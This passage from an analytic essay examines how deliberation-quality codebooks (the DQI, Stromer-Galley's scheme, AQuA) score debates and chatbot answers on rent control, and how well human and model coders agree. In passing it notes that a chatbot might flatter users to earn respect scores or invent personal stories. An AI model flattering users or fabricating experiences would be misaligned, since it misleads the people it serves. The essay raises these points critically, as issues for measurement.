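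The total also seems to favour people who speak for longer. The debate's main speakers averaged 5.5 and everyone else averaged 2.9. Several codes require only that something appear once, and a long speech has more room for a second reason or a positive remark about a group. Main speakers may well have prepared better arguments too.

### Coding a group discussion

In *Measuring Deliberation's Content*, Stromer-Galley (2007) studied what people do when researchers ask them to deliberate. She coded the discussions of 23 groups of 5 to 12 people, who talked over the internet using microphones in a 2004 experiment in Pittsburgh. Many of the city's schools were half empty because its population was falling. Residents read briefing documents and then discussed four options, including merging elementary and middle schools into "K-8" schools.

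Speakers could talk for up to three minutes and often covered several subjects, so she codes a unit smaller than a speech, which she calls a thought. A new thought begins when the speaker changes the topic or the type of talk. In her example, a woman introduces herself as Sarah, says that she likes K-8 schools and small learning communities, complains that she can't hear the others, and says thanks. This counts as four thoughts: a greeting, an opinion on the problem, a remark about the technology and another social remark. A DQI coder would score only the opinion, and only if it amounted to a demand.

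The scheme covers six elements:

- reasoned opinion, meaning an opinion that the speaker elaborates on in some way
- sources, such as the briefing documents, the media or personal experience
- disagreement
- equality, from how often and how much each person speaks
- whether people stay on topic
- engagement, such as replying to others or asking them real questions

People expressed an opinion in 55 per cent of their thoughts, and elaborated on 84 per cent of those opinions. Almost any elaboration counted towards the 84 per cent, including a story, a definition or an example. Stromer-Galley did not grade reasons for quality or count them, because she found counting exceedingly difficult in open-ended conversation. Lait's remark about washing machines, Rendel's point about abused women and the three-part argument for fathers that earned Beverly Hughes a 3 on the DQI would probably all count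 equally as elaborated opinions.

Her scheme also measures things that the DQI misses. Speakers used personal stories to support their views about a third of the time and the briefing documents about a fifth of the time. They responded to an earlier speaker in 83 per cent of turns, but disagreed in only about 6 per cent of their thoughts on schools. Of all the talk, 59 per cent was off topic, perhaps partly because about a fifth of what the moderators said was questions on other subjects.

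Stromer-Galley treats disagreement as a sign that people are hearing diverse views, whereas the DQI gives its highest mark for constructive politics to someone who proposes a compromise. These criteria are compatible, because people need to disagree before they can compromise, but a lively argument that ends without agreement would rate better under her scheme.

### How AQuA produces one number

Human coding is slow and expensive. According to *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, most empirical studies of deliberation therefore cover only a few thousand speeches. In *AQuA*, Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2024) automated the coding of online comments.

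The training data consisted of about 13,000 comments from the Facebook pages of four German news outlets. Trained coders had scored the comments from 0 (clearly not present) to 3 (clearly present) for features such as justification, sarcasm and references to other users. These scores were used to train 20 adapters, small add-ons to a language model that each predict the score for one feature.

The weight of each feature is the correlation between the experts' scores for it and ordinary readers' verdicts on the same 1,742 comments. Nine crowd workers voted on whether each comment enriched the discussion. If comments with more justification tend to win the readers' vote, justification gets a positive weight.

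$$s(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k f_k(x), \qquad \text{AQuA}(x) = 5 \cdot \frac{s(x) - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the predicted score of comment $x$ on feature $k$, and $w_k$ is that feature's weight. The second step rescales the sum to run from 0 to 5, using its lowest and highest possible values, −1.67 and 4.99.

Behrendt and colleagues tried AQuA on Europolis, a 2009 event at which citizens from across the European Union discussed migration. The lowest-scoring contribution was a question to someone called Udo about how far the problem of migrant workers was growing. The adapters gave it a 3 for asking a question, for referring to another user and for referring to what others had said. All three features have negative weights:

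$$s = 3(-0.073) + 3(-0.038) + 3(-0.028) \approx -0.42, \qquad \text{AQuA} = 5 \cdot \frac{-0.42 + 1.67}{4.99 + 1.67} \approx 0.94$$

A text with none of the 20 features would score 1.25, which is higher than the score for the question to Udo. Stromer-Galley's scheme would count the same question as engagement, and a DQI coder would skip it because it contains no demand.

AQuA's weights make it mostly a measure of whether a comment is substantial. Proposing a solution has the largest weight, 0.395, and can raise the final score by up to 0.89 points. Justification has the next largest, 0.290. Expressions of respect have a weight of 0.007, so the highest mark for it adds less than 0.02 points.

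Some weights are based on very little data. Referring to another user's personal characteristics has the third-largest weight, 0.211, but only one of the 178 comments with a score for this feature scored above zero. The weight surprised Behrendt and colleagues because theorists recommend engaging with people's positions rather than their traits. Discrimination has a small positive weight, based on eight comments. This slightly raised the score of one of the three highest-scoring Europolis contributions, which argued for giving asylum to persecuted people, because an adapter gave it the maximum for discrimination, apparently by mistake.

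### Is AQuA an automated DQI?

The DQI and AQuA both score individual contributions, and both include justification and respect. But AQuA's indicators come from a different codebook, written to study Facebook comments, and indicators with the same name can measure different things. A DQI coder checks whether a justification is complete, while the coders of the Facebook comments recorded how clearly one was present.

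AQuA has no indicator for the common good, respect for groups or compromise, and no demand rule. Its closest equivalent to respect for counterarguments is an indicator for whether a comment refers to what others have said, and such references lower the score. Its indicator for proposed solutions does not measure compromise, since a one-sided plan counts as one. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), which used AQuA on discussions between language models, lists "constructive politics" among the qualities it found, but this is a DQI category with no corresponding indicator in AQuA.

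The Europolis test might have shown that AQuA and the DQI agree anyway, because human coders had already rated the contributions on qualities close to the DQI's. Behrendt and colleagues conclude from the three contributions AQuA scored highest and the three it scored lowest that its scores approximately match the human ratings. Their examples support this only weakly. The top contribution, on wages in Poland and Germany, and the second lowest, which invites a participant called Aurore to speak, have identical human ratings for interactivity, respect, storytelling and justification. The invitation also has an additional mark for the common good. That mark is hard to believe and may be an error, but if the human ratings contain such errors, they are a poor check on AQuA. It is safer to treat AQuA as a separate measure of what readers of German online comments find enriching.

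### How good is good enough?

None of these schemes has an agreed score above which deliberation counts as good. The political theorist John Dryzek made this complaint about the DQI in 2007, calling it "just a comparative measure". A coder can use it to rank one debate above another, but both might be poor. AQuA does have a cut-off of 2.3 for calling a comment constructive, but the cut-off has no basis in a theory of deliberation. Behrendt and colleagues picked it because it worked best on one set of comments on English-language news articles.

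Bächtiger and Lindell accept Dryzek's point and doubt that anyone can set an absolute standard, because that would mean deciding how many speeches must contain good justifications before a whole debate counts as reasoned. They propose comparing debates with a best case instead, and use a Swiss parliamentary committee that met behind closed doors in the 1990s to draft a constitutional article on language. The issue was not very polarised, and the members wanted a solution that every language group could accept. Independent coders picked out four sessions that came close to the deliberative ideal.

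| | Contributions | Two or more complete justifications, or one in depth | Common good | Explicit respect | Disrespect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss committee, four best sessions | 100 | 68% | 31% | 39% | 7% |
| Swiss committee, all sessions | 158 | 53% | 22% | 26% | 10% |
| Parliaments in four countries | 4,805 | 39% | 15% | 12% | 24% |
| Europolis citizens | 943 | 10% | 16% | 16% | 4% |

(The published respect figures for the parliaments, including neutral speeches, add up to 107 per cent, so at least one of them is wrong.)

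By this benchmark, a parliament in which 39 per cent of speeches are well justified is some way short of what politicians can manage in good conditions. The sessions that coders had judged the best also scored highest on the DQI, which is encouraging, although this is only one committee working on one unusually calm issue.

Even with a benchmark, it isn't clear what to expect of different speakers. The Europolis citizens justified their views far less fully than the politicians did, but were disrespectful much less often. Whether their discussion was better depends on how much respect matters compared with reasoning. Bächtiger and Lindell suggest that this depends on the setting, because public parliamentary debates are meant to set out arguments at length, while listening and respect come more easily in private. They call their benchmarks a first and modest attempt.

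### Disagreement about the norms

Theorists disagree on what to measure, which makes a threshold harder to set. Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues distinguish two broad views of deliberation. The stricter view follows Habermas's earlier work and requires people to exchange reasons sincerely, yield to the better argument and aim for consensus. The DQI is an attempt to measure this kind of deliberation, and Habermas himself wrote that it captures "essential features of proper deliberation". The looser view also accepts storytelling, rhetoric, humour and emotion, puts more weight on outcomes, and often does not require sincerity.

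The case for the looser view is partly about fairness. Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young argue that calm, orderly argument favors people who are already privileged, so a standard based on it shuts others out. Jane Mansbridge and her co-authors also defend letting people voice their self-interest, because a group that never hears what its members want may settle on a version of the common good that overlooks some of them. Dennis Thompson thinks researchers should stop worrying about sincerity, because people's arguments matter rather than their motives.

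These disagreements affect scores. Suppose a tenant calls for a rent cap at a council meeting and describes how the last increase forced her children to change schools. If the story is her only support, the DQI's rule on illustrations limits her to a 1 for justification. Stromer-Galley would record a reasoned opinion supported by personal experience. On AQuA, the story alone could raise her score by as much as 0.24 points. Young would probably say that a debate on rents needs testimony like this.

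The looser view risks counting almost any communication as deliberation, including manipulation and threats. Bächtiger and colleagues therefore propose dividing a debate into phases. A story or an angry protest might draw attention to a problem in one phase, and people could test the claims behind it by giving reasons in another. If at least one phase contains rational discussion, the debate as a whole might be good enough. This also partly answers Dryzek, but it requires a debate with several phases, so it helps little with a single text.

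## Fitting a codebook for debates to a single answer

A chatbot's answer has no phases and no other speakers, and it might not propose anything. Steenbergen and colleagues nevertheless expected the DQI to work wherever people deliberate and leave a record, including in newspaper articles, editorials and televised debates. The scores below come from applying the published rules to three invented answers, so they are analysis and not experimental results.

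### Three answers about rent control

These are full versions of the three kinds of answer a chatbot might give on rent control:

- Refusal: "I don't take sides on political issues. Your local paper may have covered the debate."
- Overview: "Supporters say the city should cap rents, because a cap would let tenants on low incomes stay in their homes when the market rises. Opponents say the city should leave rents alone, because developers build less when they expect lower returns, and that leaves fewer flats for people who are still looking. The choice depends on which concern matters more to you."
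- Recommendation: "The city should cap yearly rent increases for sitting tenants, because a cap would let tenants on low incomes stay in their homes when the market rises. It should exempt new buildings, because developers could then still earn enough to keep building. Opponents are right that owners may let older flats run down, and that is a real drawback."

A DQI coder first looks for a demand. The refusal has none, since pointing someone to the local paper is not a proposal about rents. The overview mentions two proposals, but only as things other people want. A coder who follows the original rules should score only the recommendation and leave the other two answers blank.

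The recommendation makes two demands and gives a complete reason for each, so it gets a 3 for justification. It mentions several groups (0 for content) but also appeals to the common good by helping people on low incomes (2b). It says nothing explicitly good or bad about tenants, so respect for groups is a 1. It says opponents are right about maintenance, so respect toward counterarguments is a 3. Constructive politics is a 2 because the exemption accommodates developers' concerns, much as Michael Foster's exemption did for Welsh sheep farmers in the hunting debate. Participation is a 1 because nobody interrupted. Respect for demands is left blank because the answer supports the only proposal under discussion.

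The recommendation scores 5 on the 0-to-6 total from the 1998 Commons debate, with 3 for justification, 1 for respect for groups and 1 for its appeal to the common good.

Under a looser rule, a position counts even if the answer only reports it, and a coder can then score the overview in two ways. A coder who treats the overview as one speech has to give it a 3 for justification, because the DQI's top code is for complete justifications of two different demands. With a 1 for respect toward groups and a point for mentioning tenants on low incomes, the overview also reaches 5. A coder who scores each position separately gives the supporters' position 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and the opponents' position 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, for an average of 3.5.

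| | Refusal | Overview | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as a refusal | Yes | No | No |
| Slant score (−2 to +2, as in the Chalmers audit) | None | 0 | +1 |
| DQI total, original rule (0 to 6) | Not coded | Not coded | 5 |
| DQI total, overview coded as one speech | Not coded | 5 | 5 |
| DQI total, each reported position coded separately | Not coded | 3.5 | 5 |

The original rule puts the overview in the same category as the refusal, although a user would learn something from the overview. Coding the overview as one speech ties it with the recommendation, but the tie is fragile. Any overview that gives one complete reason for each side gets the highest score for justification, while a recommendation with a single proposal needs a second reason. Without its sentence about new buildings, the recommendation would drop to 4 and the overview would rank first.

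Courtesy can also affect the ranking. Steenbergen and colleagues also calculated a total, from 0 to 9, that includes respect for counterarguments. The recommendation scores 8 on this scale, and the overview scores 7 because it reports the opposing arguments neutrally. If the overview added that both sides raise important concerns, it would also score 8 without giving the user any new information.

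### Should an overview count at all?

The demand rule follows from Habermas's focus on what people ought to do, so it isn't an oversight. One could therefore accept the blank and say that an overview is information rather than deliberation.

This is coherent but would make the DQI nearly useless for some chatbots. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes a default of objectivity on political topics and states that "the goal isn't to offer a single answer". The more closely a model followed that policy, the fewer of its answers a DQI coder could score, and the scored answers would be exceptions to its normal behaviour.

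The rule might even favour slanted overviews. Coders may infer a demand from a complaint, as they did when Margaret Hodge objected to a man representing women's issues. If an overview kept hinting that capping rents is foolish, a coder could infer a demand, score the overview and credit its reasons. The coder could not do this for a balanced overview, because it implies no demand.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* is the closest precedent for loosening the rule. Its model coder scored any message that engaged with the policy, whether or not it contained a proposal. Only 4 of the 1,173 participants wrote nothing that qualified. The rent-control overview would qualify under this rule, but the refusal still would not.

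Shizgal and colleagues kept the demand in their version of the DQI but specified that defending an existing policy counts as one. They also criticise the index for ignoring clarifying questions. This matters for chatbots because the best first response to a user might be "Do you mean a freeze on rents or a limit on increases?"

Once reported positions count, a coder has to decide whose words to judge. For example, an overview might accurately report that some opponents call rent-controlled tenants freeloaders. If the coder treats this as the model's own remark, accurate reporting lowers the overview's score for respect. It would be better to credit reported reasons under justification and judge respect only on the model's own wording.

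The 2009 revision of the DQI added a code for examining a problem from various viewpoints, but the definition on the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki still requires at least one justification explored in depth. An overview that offers no justification of its own could therefore receive this code only if the looser rule were adopted first.

### The categories one by one

The participation category is meaningless for a single answer. *The Foundations of Deliberative Democracy* (2012) contains a later version of the category, which codes whether other people constrain the speaker by interrupting, holding private conversations, making faces or yawning. None of this happens to a chatbot, so every answer would get the same code.

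*Improving Group Deliberation* replaced participation with engagement, which is whether a speaker responds to what others have said. Jang and colleagues used a similar category, reciprocity, but treated it as undefined when a simulated citizen spoke without seeing anyone else's contributions. Similarly, engagement is worth coding in a single answer only when the user has made a point. A user who only asks a question about rent control has given no argument to respond to, but if they add that they are a landlord whose costs have doubled, a coder can check whether the answer addresses that.

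Justification transfers best to a single answer, because a coder can judge whether a reason supports a proposal without knowing who else took part in the debate. But the rule on unstated links needs rewriting, because it depends on what everyone in the debate would understand. Steenbergen's coders gave Cheryl Gillan a 0 for her fair-play demand partly because they doubted that her reasons would be obvious to other MPs. A chatbot's user may know far less about housing policy than an MP does, so an adapted codebook has to specify which reader coders should assume. A coder who imagines a housing economist will accept many more unstated links than one who imagines a first-time renter.

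The "content of justification" category transfers badly to a model's answer. Its lowest code is for statements about group interests, but a model has no constituents to represent, and an answer about rent control can hardly avoid mentioning tenants and landlords. Shizgal and colleagues reduced this problem by recording only the highest code that applies, so mentioning a group does not lower the score when the speaker also appeals to the common good.

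More seriously, the category isn't neutral between the two sides. The supporters' position in the overview scored one point more than the opponents' only because it mentioned people on low incomes. Someone who opposes rent control because owners have a right to set their own prices might never earn that point, however well they argued. The category favors utilitarian and Rawlsian arguments over arguments from rights, and using it to audit political answers would bias the results in the same way.

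Respect is the only category that appears in all six codebooks that Shizgal and colleagues compared, but they don't all apply it to the same things. The DQI covers respect for groups, proposals and counterarguments. A codebook that a model drew up from Knesset transcripts covers the tone politicians take with civil servants, experts and the public. A chatbot's answer can also show respect or disrespect for the user, which the DQI does not cover.

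Respect toward the user is the easiest kind to reward by mistake, because a model can add "Great question" to any answer and praise for the user's opinion may be flattery. The chatbot in *Improving Group Deliberation* had instructions not to praise, validate or criticise the user's stance. An adapted codebook could penalise contempt for the user without giving extra marks for compliments.

Combining the different kinds of respect makes this worse. Jang and colleagues merged the DQI's three respect categories into one scale from 0 to 2, with the top score for explicit respect toward "others or counterarguments". An answer could therefore get the top score for a kind word to the user while ignoring every objection to its proposal.

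The counterargument category needs the biggest change. The DQI codes it only if someone has already made a counterargument or the speaker anticipates one. Nobody has spoken before a single answer, so an answer that ignores every objection gets no code, while one that raises an objection and dismisses it rudely gets a 1. If the score is an average of the applicable codes, a model could score higher by leaving out objections. The coding prompt in *Improving Group Deliberation* avoids this by giving a 0 to any message that mentions no counterargument, even if nobody has made one. This rule is fair for a contested question, because informed people disagree about it and there is always an objection to find, though it seems harsh on the first person to speak in a group chat.

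The upper end of the scale also fits single answers poorly. In the Commons debate, the Conservative Robert Syms argued that women's position had improved over the previous 20 years. Labour's Jane Griffiths replied that she did not agree there was reason for complacency. The coders decided that she had ignored his argument, because her reply didn't address it. Yet Harriet Harman got a 3 for calling a concern important, though she hadn't resolved it either. Nobody can press the point within a single answer, so the top score should go to answers that respond to an objection with reasons, not to those that only call it important.

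The constructive politics code can reward a compromise the user never asked for. An answer that opposed rent control outright would get a 0 even with excellent reasons, while the cap with an exemption gets a 2. Legislators have to reach a decision together, so it makes sense to credit an MP for seeking common ground. But a user may only want to know which policy works better, and an auditor who rewarded compromise would push models toward the middle on every question.

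The category also assumes a fixed agenda. In a 1996 debate on the minimum wage, the Republican congressman Campbell opposed an increase but proposed a larger tax credit for low earners. Steenbergen and colleagues would give this a 1 instead of a 2, because the tax code was not under debate. A chatbot that suggested housing vouchers as an alternative to rent control would get a 1 for the same reason. But a user can change the subject at any time, and might need to hear about vouchers.

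### Participant, moderator or briefing document?

Most of these difficulties come from the DQI's assumption that the speaker is taking part in the debate. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022), in a chapter of *Research Methods in Deliberative Democracy*, list insufficient sensitivity to context and goals among the index's blind spots, and people disagree about what the goal of a chatbot's answer should be.

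If an assistant is a participant, it should take a position, defend it and respond to the other side. The DQI suits this role, and the recommendation fills it well. But some norms for participants make little sense for a model. *Towards Deliberating Agents* scored models in simulated policy discussions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 9.41 out of 10 for justified reasoning but only 2.43 for storytelling. Reluctance to share experiences might be a weakness in a citizen, but a chatbot has never rented a home, so a higher score for personal stories could mean that it was making them up.

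In a parliamentary debate, opponents can correct a one-sided speech, but they are usually absent from a private conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot should therefore do more to represent opposing arguments than an MP has to.

A moderator helps other people reason without giving its own opinions. In *Improving Group Deliberation*, for example, participants in one condition talked to a chatbot for seven minutes before their group discussion. Its instructions barred it from arguing for or against the policy, trying to make anyone less extreme, or inventing counterarguments just to challenge the user. It could ask people to separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and it kept its replies to two or three sentences. The researchers applied the DQI to the group discussions that followed, not to the chatbot's replies, which would have scored badly because a good question contains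 no demand and no justification.

Some of the codebooks that Shizgal and colleagues tested have separate criteria for the moderator and the speakers. One is used to assess whether a committee's chair controls interruptions, treats people fairly and steers the meeting toward practical decisions. Interruptions don't arise when a model answers one user, but the separation is sensible because a chair shouldn't argue for one side, however well.

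A briefing document should be accurate, cover the main positions and treat them comparably. When Jang and colleagues prepared simulated citizens to debate two nuclear reactors, they summarised the two sides' arguments in 339 and 342 Korean characters and randomised which summary each citizen saw first. The DQI doesn't assess accuracy, coverage of the main positions, length or order. Jürgen Gerhards's earlier study of abortion coverage in German newspapers, which Steenbergen and colleagues discuss, did address part of this by assessing how representative the people quoted were.

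Equal length is only a rough guide to balance, because two texts of the same length can affect readers very unequally. After reading the two summaries, five of the six models that Jang and colleagues tested became less supportive of finishing the reactors, one by nearly 28 percentage points. The citizens' panel became slightly more supportive after its information stage. Models are not people, and the panel had presentations and much fuller materials, so the difference doesn't prove that the summaries were slanted.

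A sentence that earns credit in one role can break the rules of another. For example, a participant who supports rent control gets credit for warning that owners may let older flats run down. A moderator might break its rules by giving the same warning if the user hadn't mentioned maintenance and the only purpose was to challenge them. In a briefing document, the warning belongs beside a comparable drawback of leaving rents alone.

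Developers' descriptions of their models only partly settle which role applies. OpenAI's default of helping users explore several perspectives is closest to a briefing document, though it also partly resembles a moderator. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) compares the model to a person who has good values and is extremely good at their job, a description that could fit a newspaper columnist, a mediator or a parliamentary researcher.

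The user's request is probably a better guide to the model's role. Someone who asks for the arguments on each side wants a briefing, someone who asks for help thinking the issue through wants a moderator, and someone who asks what the city should do has apparently asked for a recommendation. The coder should therefore read the request and identify the role before scoring the answer. Otherwise, the score will partly reflect whether the model played the role the codebook's author happened to prefer.

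### What is left of the codebook

Three categories survive for answers that either recommend something or describe a debate, although each needs new wording:

| Category | If the answer recommends something | If the answer gives an overview |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Does it connect its proposal to a reason? | Does it do this for every position it reports? |
| Counterarguments | Does it raise an objection and respond with reasons? | Does it report how each side responds to the other? |
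| Respect | Does it avoid demeaning the user, the groups affected and people who disagree? | Does it avoid this in its own words, whatever it quotes? |

A codebook for single answers leaves out participation, the content of justification and constructive politics. Clarifying questions and moderator's prompts would need a separate codebook, because it makes no sense to score justification when a model is rightly withholding its opinion.

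Both of the longer rent-control answers would lose points under these rules. The overview gives a reason for each side but leaves out how supporters respond to the worry about building. The recommendation concedes that flats may become run-down but doesn't explain why the cap is still worthwhile. The original DQI misses both weaknesses. The reduced set still wouldn't show whether an answer had picked a weak objection to respond to. Testing for that kind of slant would require mirror-image answers.

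Anyone who adapts a codebook in this way also has to state several choices, because each of them can change which model comes out ahead:

- whether to score only the answer's own proposals, reported positions as well, or anything about the policy
- whether to score the answer as a whole or each position separately
- which role the request calls for, and who decides
- how much knowledge to assume in the reader
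- whether an unscored answer counts as zero or as missing
- how to combine the categories, and whether there is a pass mark

Treating unscored answers as missing would give an excellent average to a model that refused 99 questions and answered one well. Counting them all as zero is no better under the original demand rule, because every neutral overview would get the same score as a refusal. The safest course is to report the share of unscored answers next to the average, which reintroduces something like the refusal rate.

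Combining the categories is just as open to choice. Steenbergen's team decided what to add up by looking at how the scores correlated across 56 speeches, and a single answer has no correlations to look at. Shizgal and colleagues put every category on the same scale from 1 to 4 and took the average:

$$\tilde{y} = 1 + 3 \cdot \frac{y - y_{\min}}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

Here $y$ is the original code, and $y_{\min}$ and $y_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest codes in that category. This gives a move from 0 to 1 on uninterrupted participation as much influence on the average as a move from no justification to two complete ones. *Improving Group Deliberation* adds up the original codes instead, so full marks for justification are worth three times as much as full marks for engagement. Neither method is wrong, but an auditor who used both on the same answers could get two different rankings.

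## Agreement studies with human and model coders

Two coders may read the same answer differently even when auditors have settled on a codebook and a way of adding up its scores. Researchers measure agreement between coders with several statistics, and the same set of codes can look nearly perfect on one and worthless on another.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two coders check 100 chatbot answers about rent control for respect, giving each either the top code or a lower one. Both give the top code to the same 90 answers. They disagree about the other ten, with the first coder marking down five and the second marking down the other five.

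Percent agreement is therefore 90 per cent.

Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance. Each coder gave the top code to 95 answers, so two people handing out codes at random in those proportions would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of them. The real coders did slightly worse:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx -0.05$$

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that occurred, $D_o$, with the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled all 200 codes and dealt them out again, $D_e$:

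$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e} = 1 - \frac{0.10}{0.0955} \approx -0.05$$

Alpha gives almost the same result as kappa here, but it also works with more than two coders and with missing codes, and it can count small disagreements less than large ones.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance. With $q$ codes, and $\pi_k$ as the average share of texts to which the coders give code $k$, it is:

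$$p_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{k=1}^{q} \pi_k(1-\pi_k) = 2(0.95)(0.05) = 0.095, \qquad \text{AC1} = \frac{0.90 - 0.095}{1 - 0.095} \approx 0.89$$

This estimate shrinks when one code dominates, on the assumption that agreement on an easy, common code is mostly not due to luck.

The same coders did no better than chance by kappa and alpha, and very well by AC1. AC1 is useful for judging whether another coder would probably give an answer the same code. Kappa and alpha are more useful for judging whether coders can identify the disrespectful answers, which these coders could not do reliably, since they flagged ten answers between them and agreed on none. An audit that compares chatbots on respect needs coders who can identify disrespectful answers, because the chatbots will differ mainly in those few answers.

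Scores for text written by models sometimes cluster near the top of the scale. In some of the debates that Jang and colleagues simulated, speeches averaged about 1.95 out of 2 for respect.

### The human benchmark from 2003

Steenbergen and colleagues reported 91.5 per cent agreement for the DQI, on 504 judgments about 56 speeches. Three kinds of judgment, on which every speech received the same code, account for 168 of the 461 agreements and raise the overall rate somewhat. On the remaining 336 judgments, the coders agreed 87 per cent of the time.

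That is still good, and so are most of the kappas, which go up to 0.844 for respect toward demands. The 0.615 for level of justification is near the bottom of the range. The two coders also identified the same 56 speeches as containing a demand.

The lowest kappa, 0.559 for counterarguments, is also the least informative. The coders disagreed about six speeches, but five of those disagreements were about whether the category applied. Both coders applied it to only five speeches, so the debate provides little evidence about whether people can agree on which code to assign. An audit of chatbot answers would depend on that agreement, because a contested question always has counterarguments.

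The two coders, Jürg Steiner and Marco Steenbergen, met afterwards to resolve their disagreements, but the published figures come from the codes they assigned separately.

### Model coders on speeches from Congress

Bosley (2025), in *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*, tested models from OpenAI and Google as DQI coders and found them comparable to human annotators on standard reliability measures. The models did much better when the prompt included example speeches with their correct codes, and the gains levelled off at around 25 to 50 examples.

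*Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale* (Bosley, 2024), an earlier draft with a partly different set of models, describes the method in detail. It uses more than 1,000 US Congress speeches that experts had coded for the original DQI project, on subjects such as abortion, health care and gun rights. Each prompt contained the theory behind the DQI, its rules, the start of up to four preceding speeches, and the first 3,000 characters of the speech to be scored.

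With no examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o was off by about 0.67 of a point on average, and DeepSeek Coder 2, a cheaper Chinese model, was off by almost a full point. With 25 examples, DeepSeek's average error fell to about 0.43, but its error on level of justification grew with the number of examples.

Average error is a lenient measure of agreement. On a scale from 0 to 2, someone who gave every speech a 1 without reading it would never be off by more than one point, yet the draft treats an error of that size as roughly what a good human coder would make. The average also includes participation, on which every model made almost no errors, probably because members of Congress are rarely prevented from speaking. DeepSeek's 0.43 is encouraging, but it isn't directly comparable to a kappa.

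### Two people and four models on the same texts

*Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (Feiyang Liu, bachelor's thesis, Delft University of Technology, June 2026) allows a more direct comparison because two people and four models coded the same 200 excerpts from House of Commons debates on public safety. Each excerpt was 20 to 200 words long.

Liu kept only three of the DQI's categories: level of justification, respect for groups and counterarguments. Liu scored counterarguments on a new scale, with 0 for ignoring them, 1 for mentioning one without really replying, and 2 for engaging with the reasons behind it. This scale nearly suits a codebook for chatbot answers, because kind words alone don't earn the top code.

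Liu wrote the codebook and was the lead coder, and a trained collaborator was the second. The models were two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each model scored every excerpt five times in each category. Liu took the median of the five scores, and then the median across the four models. The thesis reports these levels of agreement, using versions of AC1 and kappa that give partial credit for near misses:

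| AC1, with kappa in brackets | Justification | Respect for groups | Counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead coder and second coder | 0.78 (0.12) | 0.94 (0.25) | 0.48 (0.05) |
| Lead coder and models | 0.74 (0.10) | 0.89 (0.23) | 0.48 (0.10) |
| Second coder and models | 0.87 (0.57) | 0.93 (0.40) | 0.76 (0.17) |

Liu decided in advance that the models could stand in for a human coder if their agreement with the lead coder was within 0.10 of the second coder's. The models met this standard in all three categories when agreement was measured by AC1. The estimates stayed within that margin when Liu dropped any one of the models or combined their scores differently, although the thesis did not test different wordings of the prompt. Liu concludes that the models could code justification and respect on their own, but should code counterarguments only alongside a person.

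Kappa, which Liu's plan had originally named as the main statistic, shows much weaker agreement. Liu switched to AC1 because most excerpts got the same code, which can lower kappa even when coders agree. That reason holds for respect, where about 90 per cent of the excerpts got the middle code, but not for counterarguments. There, the lead coder gave the top code to 47.5 per cent of the excerpts, and the second coder gave it to 1 per cent. On 85 of the 200 excerpts, the lead coder gave a 2 and the second coder gave a 0. The coders were applying different standards, so the kappa of 0.05 is a fair measure of their agreement.

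Some of the AC1 figures also look too high. On counterarguments, the lead coder and the models gave the same code to 45 per cent of the excerpts. On average, they gave codes 0, 1 and 2 to 57.75, 11.75 and 30.5 per cent. Putting these numbers into Gwet's standard formula gives

$$p_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.244 + 0.104 + 0.212) = 0.28, \qquad \text{AC1} = \frac{0.45 - 0.28}{1 - 0.28} \approx 0.24$$

Giving half credit for codes that are one step apart lowers this figure to about 0.17, whereas the thesis reports 0.48. The same method gives about 0.29 for the two human coders, which would put the models just outside Liu's margin of 0.10. The thesis may use a different variant of the statistic, but its kappas for the lead coder and the models match its counts on respect and counterarguments, so the kappas and raw counts are safer to rely on.

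The coders disagreed over counterarguments because the lead coder gave credit for any real engagement with an opposing view, even if the speaker never mentioned that view, while the second coder required an explicit rebuttal. The models' scores also differed on this point. When a speaker answered an objection that nobody had raised, one model gave a 2 for responding to it, another gave a 1, and a third gave a 0 because the speaker had not engaged with any opposing position. Claude Sonnet scored another excerpt as a 1 on one run and a 0 on the next, with nearly identical reasoning.

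This would happen often with chatbots, because a user who only asks a question hasn't raised any objections. For example, the rent-control recommendation exempts new buildings so that developers "could then still earn enough to keep building", which answers the worry that rent caps discourage building without stating that worry. Liu suggests rewriting the top code and adding worked examples from the excerpts on which the coders disagreed, which seems better than looking for a more capable model.

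### Why agreement on justification varies so much

Deliberative democrats care most about reasons, so auditors would most like to trust the scores for level of justification. Reported agreement on this category, however, ranges from very good to very poor.

The lowest figure comes from Shizgal and colleagues, who had six models apply the DQI to 100 transcripts of Knesset committee meetings. They cut the transcripts into 700 segments of up to 1,500 words, had the models score each segment, and averaged the scores for each meeting. Alpha averaged 0.40 across the DQI's categories, about the threshold for moderate agreement. It was 0.60 for respect toward groups but only 0.08 for justification.

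One of the highest agreement figures comes from *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, in which Google's Gemma 4 scored chat messages from group discussions. The researchers compared its scores with those from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and from panels of three people recruited online. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts rather than from the coders.

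| Study | Texts | Coders | Agreement on justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steenbergen and colleagues | 56 Commons speeches | Two authors of the DQI | Kappa 0.62 |
| Delft thesis | 200 short Commons excerpts | Two people | AC1 0.78, kappa 0.12 |
| *Improving Group Deliberation* | 7,925 chat messages in English | Two Google models | ICC 0.81 |
| *Improving Group Deliberation* | 89 of the chat messages | Gemma 4 and panels of three people | ICC 0.67 |
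| Jang and colleagues | 630 model-written speeches in Korean | Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kappa 0.27 |
| Jang and colleagues | 105 of the speeches | Two of the researchers | Kappa 0.19 |
| Shizgal and colleagues | 100 Knesset transcripts in Hebrew | Six models | Alpha 0.08 |

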